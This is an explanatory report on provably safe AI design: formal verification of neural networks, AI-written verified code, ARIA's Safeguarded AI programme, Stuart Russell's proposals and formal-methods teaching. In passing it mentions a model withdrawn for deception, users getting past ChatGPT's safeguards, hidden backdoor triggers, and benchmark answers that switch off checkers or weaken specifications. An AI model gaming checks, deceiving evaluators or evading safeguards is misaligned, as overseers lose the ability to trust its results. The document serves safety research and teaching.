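# Education, professional standards and technical standards as channels for spreading provably safe AI design

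## What provable safety means and how design practice spreads

Provably safe AI is artificial intelligence designed so that its makers can prove mathematically, under stated assumptions, that it has a stated safety property. Engineers have long sought this kind of assurance. They certify a bridge by calculating the load on each part and comparing it with what the part can bear, rather than by loading the bridge until it falls. In computer science, the equivalent is formal methods, which are techniques for describing a system mathematically and proving that it has given properties. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that chip makers routinely verify their designs before production, as do the developers of some security protocols and high-stakes software.

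Developers build most AI by training a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers are set from data rather than by a programmer, and then testing how it behaves. Some researchers want developers to instead design AI so that its safety can be proved. These researchers have written much about what the proofs would look like, but less about how programmers in ordinary companies would come to produce them. The method can protect people only if developers use it. In other branches of engineering, better design methods have spread mainly through university teaching, professional rules and technical standards. Whether provably safe AI design can spread the same way depends first on what exactly the method consists of.

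### The parts of a guarantee

The fullest definition comes from the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, including the effects of its outputs. The verifier is a program or procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The specification should also encode a level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where it cannot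 be exact, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

This is somewhat wider than strict provable safety, because a guarantee may also be an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. A standardised set of tests is level 2, and automated searches for inputs that make the system misbehave are levels 4 and 5. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires that a human can read and check the proof. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

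Specifications also range from easy to hard to write. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay inside a given region. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on endless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people might want in all contexts, which is too broad a goal to plan work around.

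The argument for doing this work is that testing alone cannot establish that a system is safe. Testers can show that a fault exists, which is valuable. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI would have learned much less from clean results. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. In the extreme case, someone could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find.

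Testing can estimate a failure rate, but the estimate depends on conditions staying the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even that inference is generous, because a car with a true rate of exactly one per million has about a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million miles without a failure. The estimate also stops holding if the roads change, for instance if human drivers learn that these cars are cautious and drive more aggressively around them. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases that nobody thought to test.

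The paper uses bridges to show how theory can improve safety. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is suggestive, but the two figures cannot separate the effect of theory from that of better steel or stricter inspection. The theory also made bridges safer only once builders had learned it or were required to follow it.

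A safety proof can fail in practice if its world model is wrong. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, this bound is about 90 per cent, which is poor for anything dangerous, even though the proof may be flawless. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Yu (2026) concludes that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone, since errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

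Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form no human can audit.

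### A proof in miniature

A very small network is enough to show what a verifier does. Let a single number x go in and a single number y come out, with two intermediate values on the way:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The operation "max(0, …)", which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a standard building block of neural networks. Suppose x is a scaled blood reading and y is the dose that an infusion pump delivers. The specification is that y is at most 1.4. The world model is the single assumption that x lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

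The verifier here is interval arithmetic, which finds the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. As x runs from 0.4 to 0.6, 2x − 0.5 runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Over the same range, 1 − x runs from 0.6 down to 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends puts y between 0.7 and 1.3. Since 1.3 is less than 1.4, the specification holds for every reading in the range. Sampling could not have established this, because the range contains infinitely many readings. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) applies the same procedure to image classifiers, computing a range for each unit in every layer of the network.

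The tighter specification "y is at most 1.2" is also true, but the interval calculation does not prove it because its upper limit is 1.3. Both expressions are positive throughout the range, so the max operations change nothing, and y = (2x − 0.5) + (1 − x) = x + 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0.9 to 1.1.

The slack arises because h₁ reaches its maximum at x = 0.6 and h₂ at x = 0.4, but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as though one reading could produce both. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for inputs between 0 and 1 the interval method gives a range of −1 to 1.

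Better methods keep track of how the quantities depend on one another. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval bounds as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding techniques, and describes two tighter ones, DeepPoly and α-CROWN, that carry linear relations through the network but take more computation. Another option is to keep the intervals and split the input range in two. For x from 0.4 to 0.5 the upper limit on y is 1.1, and for x from 0.5 to 0.6 it is 1.2, which is just enough. With one input, the split adds almost no computation. With n inputs, halving each range leaves 2ⁿ boxes to check, and commercial networks have many inputs, so how far these methods scale matters a great deal.

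A system may be safe even if it has not been proved safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every system that complies with a policy when those systems can be arbitrarily complex. A stronger verifier will certify more of them, but a rule that admits only proved systems will always exclude some safe ones. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how much of that loss to accept.

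Neither bound on y proves that the patient is safe. An output of 1.4 may already be an overdose. The sensor may drift, or a very sick patient may have a reading of 0.8, and in either case the proof no longer holds because its assumption is false. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties that relate inputs to outputs, like the bound on y, from properties that relate inputs to outcomes, like "no patient receives a harmful dose". Proving the second kind requires a model of the pump and of the human body. The hardware matters too, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they ran on.

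Russell's own programme starts from the specification, which he thinks nobody can write out completely for a capable machine acting in the real world. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people fix an objective and the machine pursues it, so a badly chosen objective does more damage the better the machine works. According to Fortune (2026), the research centre he founded at Berkeley in 2016 advocates provably beneficial AI, which would be uncertain about human preferences and provably good for the people it serves. The formal version is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The machine begins with a probability distribution over the possibilities and updates it from what the human does, requests or forbids. Under certain assumptions about that initial distribution, one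 can prove that a machine which solves the game has nonnegative value to the human, and that a machine uncertain about the human's preferences has a nonnegative incentive to let the human switch it off. Nonnegative includes zero, so these theorems don't guarantee a positive benefit or a positive incentive to allow shutdown. Solving the game is also hard, and earlier researchers had mostly managed toy cases with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰. Paired with a simulated human player, it cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 while the pair finished more of the house, and it also saved real players work. These experiments measured the assistant's usefulness and did not prove that it is beneficial.

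### Russell's question of adoption

Near the end of *If We Succeed*, Russell writes that even if researchers overcome all these obstacles, the "issue of adoption" remains. He divides it into how to get broad agreement on suitable design principles and how to ensure that only suitably designed systems are used.

Russell proposes that researchers first agree among themselves on the basic ideas of provably beneficial AI and on design templates for it. A design template is a reusable design with established safety properties, which later developers don't have to establish again. Policy-makers would then have a concrete basis for considering what regulations make sense. Russell expects economic incentives to help at an early stage, because a failure would hurt a whole industry as well as the victim and the firm that caused it. He sees a small precedent in the machine-checkable standards that phone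 applications already have to meet.

This order makes sense because a rule written before any template exists tends to be vague or to require something nobody can build. With templates, ordinary developers also don't have to do their own research, just as a structural engineer looks up the strength of a standard beam instead of deriving it from mechanics.

Researchers have so far completed the first step only in part. They agree on what to study, but not on a design that a textbook author or standards committee could adopt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities and gives three examples: distilling what a network has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified components. Even close allies differ on the template itself. In *Provably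 Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of such networks too messy to verify easily. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then turn those algorithms into ordinary code with a proof attached. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group that includes both Tegmark and Omohundro, leave open how the core system is produced, as long as a verifier approves what it does, and treat the various approaches as a portfolio.

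Russell has since put more weight on rules that can apply before templates exist. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) concedes that "safe" is too general a property to define and prove, since it varies with context and culture. He wants regulators to draw red lines around obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers, and to require developers to show in advance that their systems will not cross them. He repeated the point to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), saying that general AI has so many uses that one can hardly write down all the ways it might do harm. By October 2026 he was calling for compulsory state certification before release, as for passenger aircraft, according to the Ukrainian news report *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (InternetUA, 2026).

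In the 2022 essay, researchers supply the design and regulation follows, but a red line would instead make companies find a design. When companies protest that they cannot make high-confidence statements about their systems, Russell replies that they chose a technology about which such statements are impossible, and that this is their problem. He may well be right that the companies are to blame. But as long as no template exists, requiring proof in practice bans many systems, and a legislature that would happily adopt a proven design may not want to go that far.

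Russell was "less sanguine" in 2022 about the second part of the question, keeping unsuitable systems out of use, because a villain can simply remove the safety features and the world has a poor record against malicious software. The 2024 talk has a more definite proposal, based on proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program travels with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Computers today run almost any program they receive, but Russell would have the hardware refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same thing and call for global industry standards to bring it about. The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. The checker for one proof system, Metamath, takes about 300 lines of code.

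The obvious way to evade hardware checks is to use a chip that doesn't perform them. Russell proposes designing compliant software so that it won't run on such chips, which would cut their owners off from useful software. This would strongly deter ordinary users but have less effect on a determined group that writes its own software. It would also require chip makers and software companies worldwide to build to the same rules, so it depends on how such rules spread.

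### Three channels

Here, a channel is a route by which a research result becomes ordinary practice. Education reaches students years before most of them decide anything about a product. Bomke reports in *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (2026) that more than 1,500 universities teach from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, so a new chapter there could introduce a design method to a large part of the next generation. But students do the exercises because there is an exam. Afterwards, only habit and the convenience of doing what they already know keep them using the method, and an employer in a hurry can override both.

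Professional standards apply to people already working in a field. They include codes of ethics, certificates and, in some fields, licences that the law requires for practice. They put pressure on individuals, since an engineer who breaks the rules may lose a membership or a livelihood. Courts add to this pressure in negligence cases, where they ask whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution they expect of a competent person or firm. A profession's customs help to show what that level is. All of this requires a profession with a recognisable boundary and some control over who may enter.

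Technical standards are published requirements for products or for the organisations that make them. A firm may follow a standard because a large customer writes it into a contract, an insurer asks for it, the firm's parts would otherwise not fit other firms' parts, or the law requires it.

The three channels would each use the same knowledge about the infusion pump differently. A lecturer can set the interval calculation as homework, and students who do it will understand why the method fails to prove the limit of 1.2. A professional code could forbid engineers to certify a dose limit as proved when they have only tested it. A product standard, which sets properties the product must have, could require the manufacturer to prove the limit over a stated range of readings. A process standard, which sets how an organisation must work, might require the manufacturer to keep a documented procedure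 for choosing and reviewing dose limits, but a firm could comply fully without proving anything about the pump.

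## Which safety methods are ready to be taught or standardised

Lecturers can teach and standards committees can require only methods that somebody already knows how to use. Engineers have been able to prove strong properties of ordinary software for years, though at great expense. They can also prove narrow properties of small neural networks, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave safely when the public uses it.

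### Ordinary software around an AI system

Every AI product contains a lot of software that isn't trained, such as the operating system, the code that gives a model access to files, and the code that turns its output into commands for a machine. A well-known example of proving such software correct is seL4, a microkernel, or small operating-system core that controls what every other program can access. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to Nora Ammann, who directs the British research programme Safeguarded AI, in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. At that rate, about 340 lines per person per year, a million lines would take nearly 3,000 person-years.

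The effort improved security in HACMS, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA ran between 2012 and 2017. Its engineers built verified flight-control software for, among other things, a manned helicopter, and expert red teams could not break in. Ammann still concedes that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument" and have not become industry standard.

Proofs about the software around a model can constrain even a very large model. Engineers who verify the sandbox in which an AI agent runs can prove that the agent cannot open a network connection or write outside its own folder. The proof holds only if the hardware works as described and the specification covers every way out of the sandbox. It does not cover what the agent writes inside the folder, which a person may later read, believe and act on.

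### Verified code written by AI

AI is now reducing the work needed to produce such proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) measured how far this had gone. Vericoding means having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. An automatic solver fills in many steps of the proof in Dafny and in Verus, which works on Rust programs, while the writer has to supply more of the argument in Lean, a proof assistant.

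One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires that, if both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the output does too and its value equals the sum of the input values. The model writes the program and the proof. A script then rejects answers that bypass the check, for instance by switching the checker off or by changing the specification to one that anything satisfies. The checker accepts each remaining answer or returns error messages. If it returns errors, the model tries again, up to five times on most tasks.

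Together, the nine models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model managed 67.5 per cent in Dafny, 30.9 in Verus and 17.9 in Lean, which is closer to what a developer with one subscription would have seen. Tegmark (2025), in the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, gives the combined figures and predicts that they will soon be much better.

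The tasks were also small. Most have solutions of under 100 lines, and the models failed more often as their programs grew longer. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the successes by hand. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended.

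Later scores depend heavily on the test. On DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs, the best result rose from 68 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent for one model and 96 per cent for all models together. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that DafnyBench supplies finished programs and requires models only to add the missing proof hints. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the harder task of writing classical algorithms and proving them correct. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds of repair, reached 43 per cent in Dafny and 12 per cent in both Verus and Lean. Models coped with sorting and simple data structures but struggled with graph algorithms. Newer models now exist and would probably score higher, but the gap between the two tests suggests that 96 per cent on DafnyBench does not mean the problem is nearly solved.

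A few projects have gone beyond exercises. Ammann reports that the team behind Lean used general-purpose AI to port zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Tegmark's group is trying to verify the messaging app Signal. If such projects become routine, the cost of seL4 will no longer indicate what proof costs.

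### What a cheap proof leaves open

AI has also made rapid progress on computer-checked proofs in pure mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, as Ammann notes in SoTA Letters. By August 2025 another system, Seed-Prover, had proved 78 per cent of a set of past olympiad problems stated in formal language, according to Bursuc and colleagues. It scored 99.6 per cent on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, compared with about 50 per cent for the best system in mid-2024.

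Finding proofs about AI systems may well take little effort soon, but someone must first write the specification and the world model. A mathematical problem comes with its specification already written. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a very long proof but can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what every term means, and proving the theorem requires no world model because no fact about the physical world could make it false.

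In the previous section's infusion pump example, somebody had to choose the dose limit of 1.4 and the range of readings from 0.4 to 0.6. Those numbers come from pharmacology and patient measurements, and proof search cannot derive them from axioms. The specification was also incomplete, because a network that always outputs zero satisfies "the dose is at most 1.4" but gives the patient no medicine. A strong prover will find that solution quickly because it is the easiest to prove. Bursuc and colleagues saw models produce similarly trivial programs wherever a specification was weak enough to allow them.

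In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI agent wrote verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. The researchers translated those programs into Python and ran the problems' original tests. Only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The translation may account for some of these failures because Python is slow, but the specifications defined only the correct answer and set no limit on running time. A program that steers a car fails if it produces the correct answer too late.

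In *Safeguarded AI*, the current statement of her programme's aims, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will then have to audit more carefully. She adds that whoever receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use, a problem mathematicians never face. This suggests that a course should spend more time on writing and criticising specifications than on finding proofs by hand.

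### Small neural networks

The best evidence on neural networks comes from an annual competition between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them on a rented machine with one graphics processor, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

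That is 94 per cent, but entrants vote on which sets of problems count, and the people who propose the problems fit them to the time available. The same organisers call neural network verification "an open problem", and the sizes of the networks show why. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that entrants had to determine whether small changes to between one and all 150,528 of its input values could alter the classification. The vision transformers, image networks with the same basic architecture as language models, had at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut them to two or three layers because full-sized ones are too hard to verify, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images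 correctly.

Verifying a small network takes modest computing time, but the time rises quickly as networks grow. One old benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, a single property took from seconds to days, while the 2026 competition allowed under two minutes per property. In a harder test, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to verify six image classifiers. It timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, after about 35 days of machine time on those images alone.

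A company that adopts the method today may also have to sell a less accurate product. One of those six classifiers labelled 84 per cent of small photographs correctly, and for 66 per cent the tool could prove that the correct label would stay the same if any of the photograph's brightness values changed by up to 2/255 of the scale. A classifier of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled only 57 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35 per cent.

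Some problems in the competition come close to a full safety argument on a very small scale. In these, the verifier checks that a controller keeps a system safe, using a kind of induction. Suppose an automatic valve fills a tank that overflows above level 10. At each step the valve adds 1 unit if the level is 8 or less and nothing otherwise, while users draw off some amount or none. Call every level up to 9 "good". From a level of 8 or less, the next level is at most 9. From a level between 8 and 9, the valve adds nothing, so the next level is again at most 9. A tank that starts at a good level therefore stays at one and never overflows. The verifier checks the two facts behind this argument, that every good state is safe and that every good state leads only to good states. In the competition, a neural network defines the good states, and the systems have between two and six variables.

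The argument about the tank assumes that water enters only through the valve. If rain can fall in, the proof does not apply to the tank, however carefully the tool checked it. Other problem sets have a similar gap. In one, networks of about 4,000 parameters classify sentences, including questions to a medical chatbot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier proves that the small network gives the same label to every point in a box drawn around several rewordings. Nobody has proved that the next patient's rewording will fall inside that box.

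The tools themselves can also be wrong. The organisers marked 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample. Many tools also wrongly assume that computers do exact arithmetic. When a verifier reports that a property holds, users mostly have to trust the result. The organisers' longer-term aim is to make every tool output a proof that a separate program can check.

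Parts of this are ready to be taught. One entry, SuperSimple, is a minimal, well-documented verifier designed for education. It searches for a counterexample and then tries the kind of bounds introduced in the previous section. This settled 1,551 of the problems, but only 544 of those results were proofs that a property held. The field has also begun to standardise how it writes specifications for neural networks. In 2026 it released a second version of VNN-LIB, a common language for these specifications, with a formal grammar, and every set of problems in the main track used it. A committee could already ask the maker of a small controller to state the controller's input ranges and output limits in VNN-LIB and to prove that the limits hold.

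### Large models in the open world

In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) put the size of ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters. That is more than a thousand times the size of the largest network in the 2026 competition, and about two million times the size of the largest cut-down transformer. No tool in the competition attempted a network of ChatGPT's size, so no one can say what resources that would take.

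In the competition, verifiers check whether an output number stays within limits, or a label stays the same, when the input changes a little. A faster verifier still could not check for harmful advice, because, as the previous section explained, nobody knows how to write the specification.

Statistical methods can handle larger networks. One of the competing tools, NNV, has a mode that draws samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Such guarantees depend on future inputs resembling the samples, and people who attack a chatbot deliberately choose inputs that don't. For large models, the practical option is to prove that the software around them limits what they can access.

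### Safeguarded AI

Even the Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to do more, has moved in this direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, began the £59 million programme in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the position paper on guaranteed safe AI. The original plan was to use advanced AI in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified layer that checks what the AI proposes to do.

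In late 2025, just before applications closed, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every recent frontier model had exceeded his expectations, so the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive without his funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this to software tools for modelling and proof, then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's home page, explains that the plan had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which had proved false.

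Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as adviser. She said in a May 2026 statement that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is paying £22 million for eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks their work. A later funding call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and had a deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme ends in late 2027.

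ARIA's stated reasons for stopping are about speed and politics; it did not stop because a proof failed. But one of the best-funded attempts to constrain AI with mathematical guarantees in the physical world now spends its new money mainly on verifying conventional software. The team on one of the earlier projects, which continues, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains in order to model them. AI agents may soon write the proofs in days, but the wider aim would still require this kind of research into how each system works.

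### The dispute over modelling the world

In the subtitle of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call proof "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of task). They start from the fact that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People can easily check a proof without trusting the machine that found it. Where no proof of safety exists, they think a hostile AI will very likely find the weakness and use it. On this view, people without a proof might still turn out to have been safe, but they couldn't know it beforehand.

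They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Under their proposal, the design software would produce only what is provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

Critics reply that the world cannot be modelled well enough for such proofs to exist, and the DNA machine supports their point. Proving a sequence harmless would require a model that predicts which protein the sequence produces, what that protein does in a human body, and how an infection spreads from one person through a population. Biology has no such model with reliable error bounds. The machine could instead prove that an order matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. That would be valuable, but it would not rule out a newly designed virus, because the virus would not be on the list.

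One reply is to choose properties that need little knowledge of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with computer security, where they find it "quite easy" to specify that nobody gains access without valid credentials. This is a sensible place to start, and ARIA has turned to computer security too. Even there, a specification needs some knowledge of the world, because a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

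Ammann's programme instead allows for the model being wrong sometimes. A monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows, and if they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over. In the tank example, a gauge showing the level rising with the valve shut would reveal the rain. This works where there is time to react and a safe state to return to, as there often is in a factory. There is no equivalent once an AI has sent a persuasive email or published a dangerous recipe.

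Tegmark's own reply is the plan described in the previous section, to deploy proved code extracted from neural networks instead of the networks themselves. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. If he is right, nobody would need to verify enormous networks. But developers would still need to model the world accurately, because code that flies a rocket is only as safe as the model of the rocket. It is also hard to see how to specify a program that recognises a pedestrian.

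The critics' case is stronger for outcomes in society at large, while Tegmark and Omohundro's is stronger for components with clear boundaries. Even so, calling provable safety "the only path" is an overstatement. As the previous section noted, some safe systems will always lie beyond what a given verifier can prove, so a missing proof does not show that a system has a weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their scheme to drug approval, where a company must prove safety to the regulator. But drug companies do that with clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients. Society accepts many technologies on such evidence, and whether it should accept advanced AI on the same terms depends on a judgement about how bad a failure could be.

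Since 2023, AI has advanced quickly at writing code and proving that it meets a specification, so the most important part of the dispute is now the specification itself. Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it complies. They thought the last two steps were the hard ones. They wanted humans to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and the critics' objection applies to that step.

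### Russell's missing template

In his testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Russell said that regulators could not yet require AI developers to follow "an accepted template with reasonably guaranteed safety properties", as they can with standard designs for nuclear power stations. He said the technical understanding for this did not exist. Continuing the comparison, he said that two methods companies use to improve a model after its basic training "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". One method is based on people's ratings of the model's answers, and the other is known as constitutional AI.

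His statement still holds for general-purpose models at the end of 2026. No verifier handles them, nobody has written the specification, and the programme that was meant to put them behind gatekeepers has turned to other work. A law therefore could not require such a template today, because none exists.

Russell's claim is now too strong for narrower systems. A small network with proved output limits, inside a verified sandbox with a monitor and a backup controller, is recognisably a template, and engineers have built each of its parts. But it is not yet "accepted", to use Russell's word. Formal methods remain a specialist's trade, and most developers have never written a specification that a machine could check.

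## How formal methods and AI safety enter university courses

Developers who have never written a machine-checkable specification probably took degrees that didn't require one. Petre (2026), in *FM4All FME Guidelines for Teaching Formal Methods*, estimates that roughly 15 to 25 per cent of universities teach formal methods, and that well under 300,000 of the world's 30 million or more software engineers can apply them. Petre, a computer scientist at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, is campaigning for the subject and does not explain how she reached these figures. But even if the true number of engineers with the skill were five times higher, they would make up only about 5 per cent of the profession.

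### The route into a degree

A new subject usually starts as a specialist seminar. A lecturer who does research on it offers a course to graduate students, the department agrees to list it, and teaching can begin within a year. Few students take it, and it often ends when the lecturer leaves.

A textbook lets people teach a subject without having done the research. Its authors choose what to include partly based on what they think lecturers will adopt. New research can reach a textbook within a few years. Russell and his colleagues published the assistance game, in which a machine has to learn what a human wants, in 2016. By 2020 it was in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, partly because Russell wrote that textbook with Norvig.

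The preface to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* drops the earlier editions' assumption that the designer gives the machine a fixed objective. A chapter on decisions explains why a machine that is unsure what people want could have reason to defer to them, a later chapter introduces assistance games, and one near the end discusses AI safety. But the chapters on search, planning and game playing, which contain many of the algorithms that students program for homework, still mostly start from a given goal. A lecturer can therefore teach a whole term from the book without covering the new approach. At least 1,500 universities use the book, but that figure doesn't show how many of their students learn about the change.

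Curriculum guidelines have a wider reach, since departments around the world use them as a reference. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of computing's main professional societies, published the first set in 1968 and later began working with the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS). Their 2013 edition, CS2013, describes the revision cycle as roughly ten years. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined the two societies for the current edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), published in 2024.

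Seventeen volunteers steered CS2023. According to ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Principles and Processes* (2024), the societies and their committees chose eight of them. The other nine were self-nominated educators selected through interviews in April 2021. Each had to commit at least ten hours a month. Smaller committees wrote the chapters. Titus Winters of Google chaired the software engineering committee, whose members came from universities and from companies such as NVIDIA.

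The campaign to put formal methods in the core of CS2023 began late. ACM's *SE Version Alpha* (2022), a draft from June 2022, already gave the subject zero core hours. Petre dates the campaign to December 2022, when Brijesh Dongol, a member of the programming languages committee, told a meeting of the association Formal Methods Europe how little the new edition would contain. The campaigners contacted the chairs, who asked whether every computer scientist needs to know formal methods, whether they weren't just for safety-critical industry, and whether the current teaching wasn't already adequate. Thirty-five authors answered in a journal special issue, which Formal Methods Europe's *Does every Computer Scientist need to know Formal Methods?* (2024) summarises. The final CS2023 report is dated January 2024, so most of these answers came too late to affect it.

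The campaigners are drafting a chapter for the next edition. Petre's timetable includes rounds of public comment until February 2028, and the edition would appear around 2033 if it follows the usual cycle.

The main accreditor for computing programmes in the United States is ABET, a non-profit organisation whose volunteers write the criteria and inspect each programme, normally every six years. Accreditation in computer science is voluntary, and some leading departments do without it.

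The department then decides whether to require the subject, and it can later reverse that decision. In a degree review, the University of New South Wales in Sydney (UNSW, 2022) noted that the removal of a core course and changes in staff had affected the content of its formal methods teaching. A famous result nearby evidently doesn't secure the subject's place in a degree, since researchers in Sydney, some of them from UNSW, had verified seL4, the operating-system core described in the previous section.

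A subject doesn't have to pass through these stages in order. A lecturer in charge of a compulsory course can add new material to it next term. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's chip design courses spread from 1978 without needing a guideline.

### What the guidelines and accreditors require

CS2023 has 270 core hours, which means hours of classroom instruction on topics that every graduate must know. Petre counts about 40 such hours to a typical course, so the core would fill about seven courses. Some of the totals are:

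| Subject | Core hours in CS2023 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 55 |
| Basic software development | 43 |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 18 |
| Artificial intelligence | 12 |
| Data management | 10 |
| Software engineering | 6 |
| Security | 6 |
| Formal methods | 0 |

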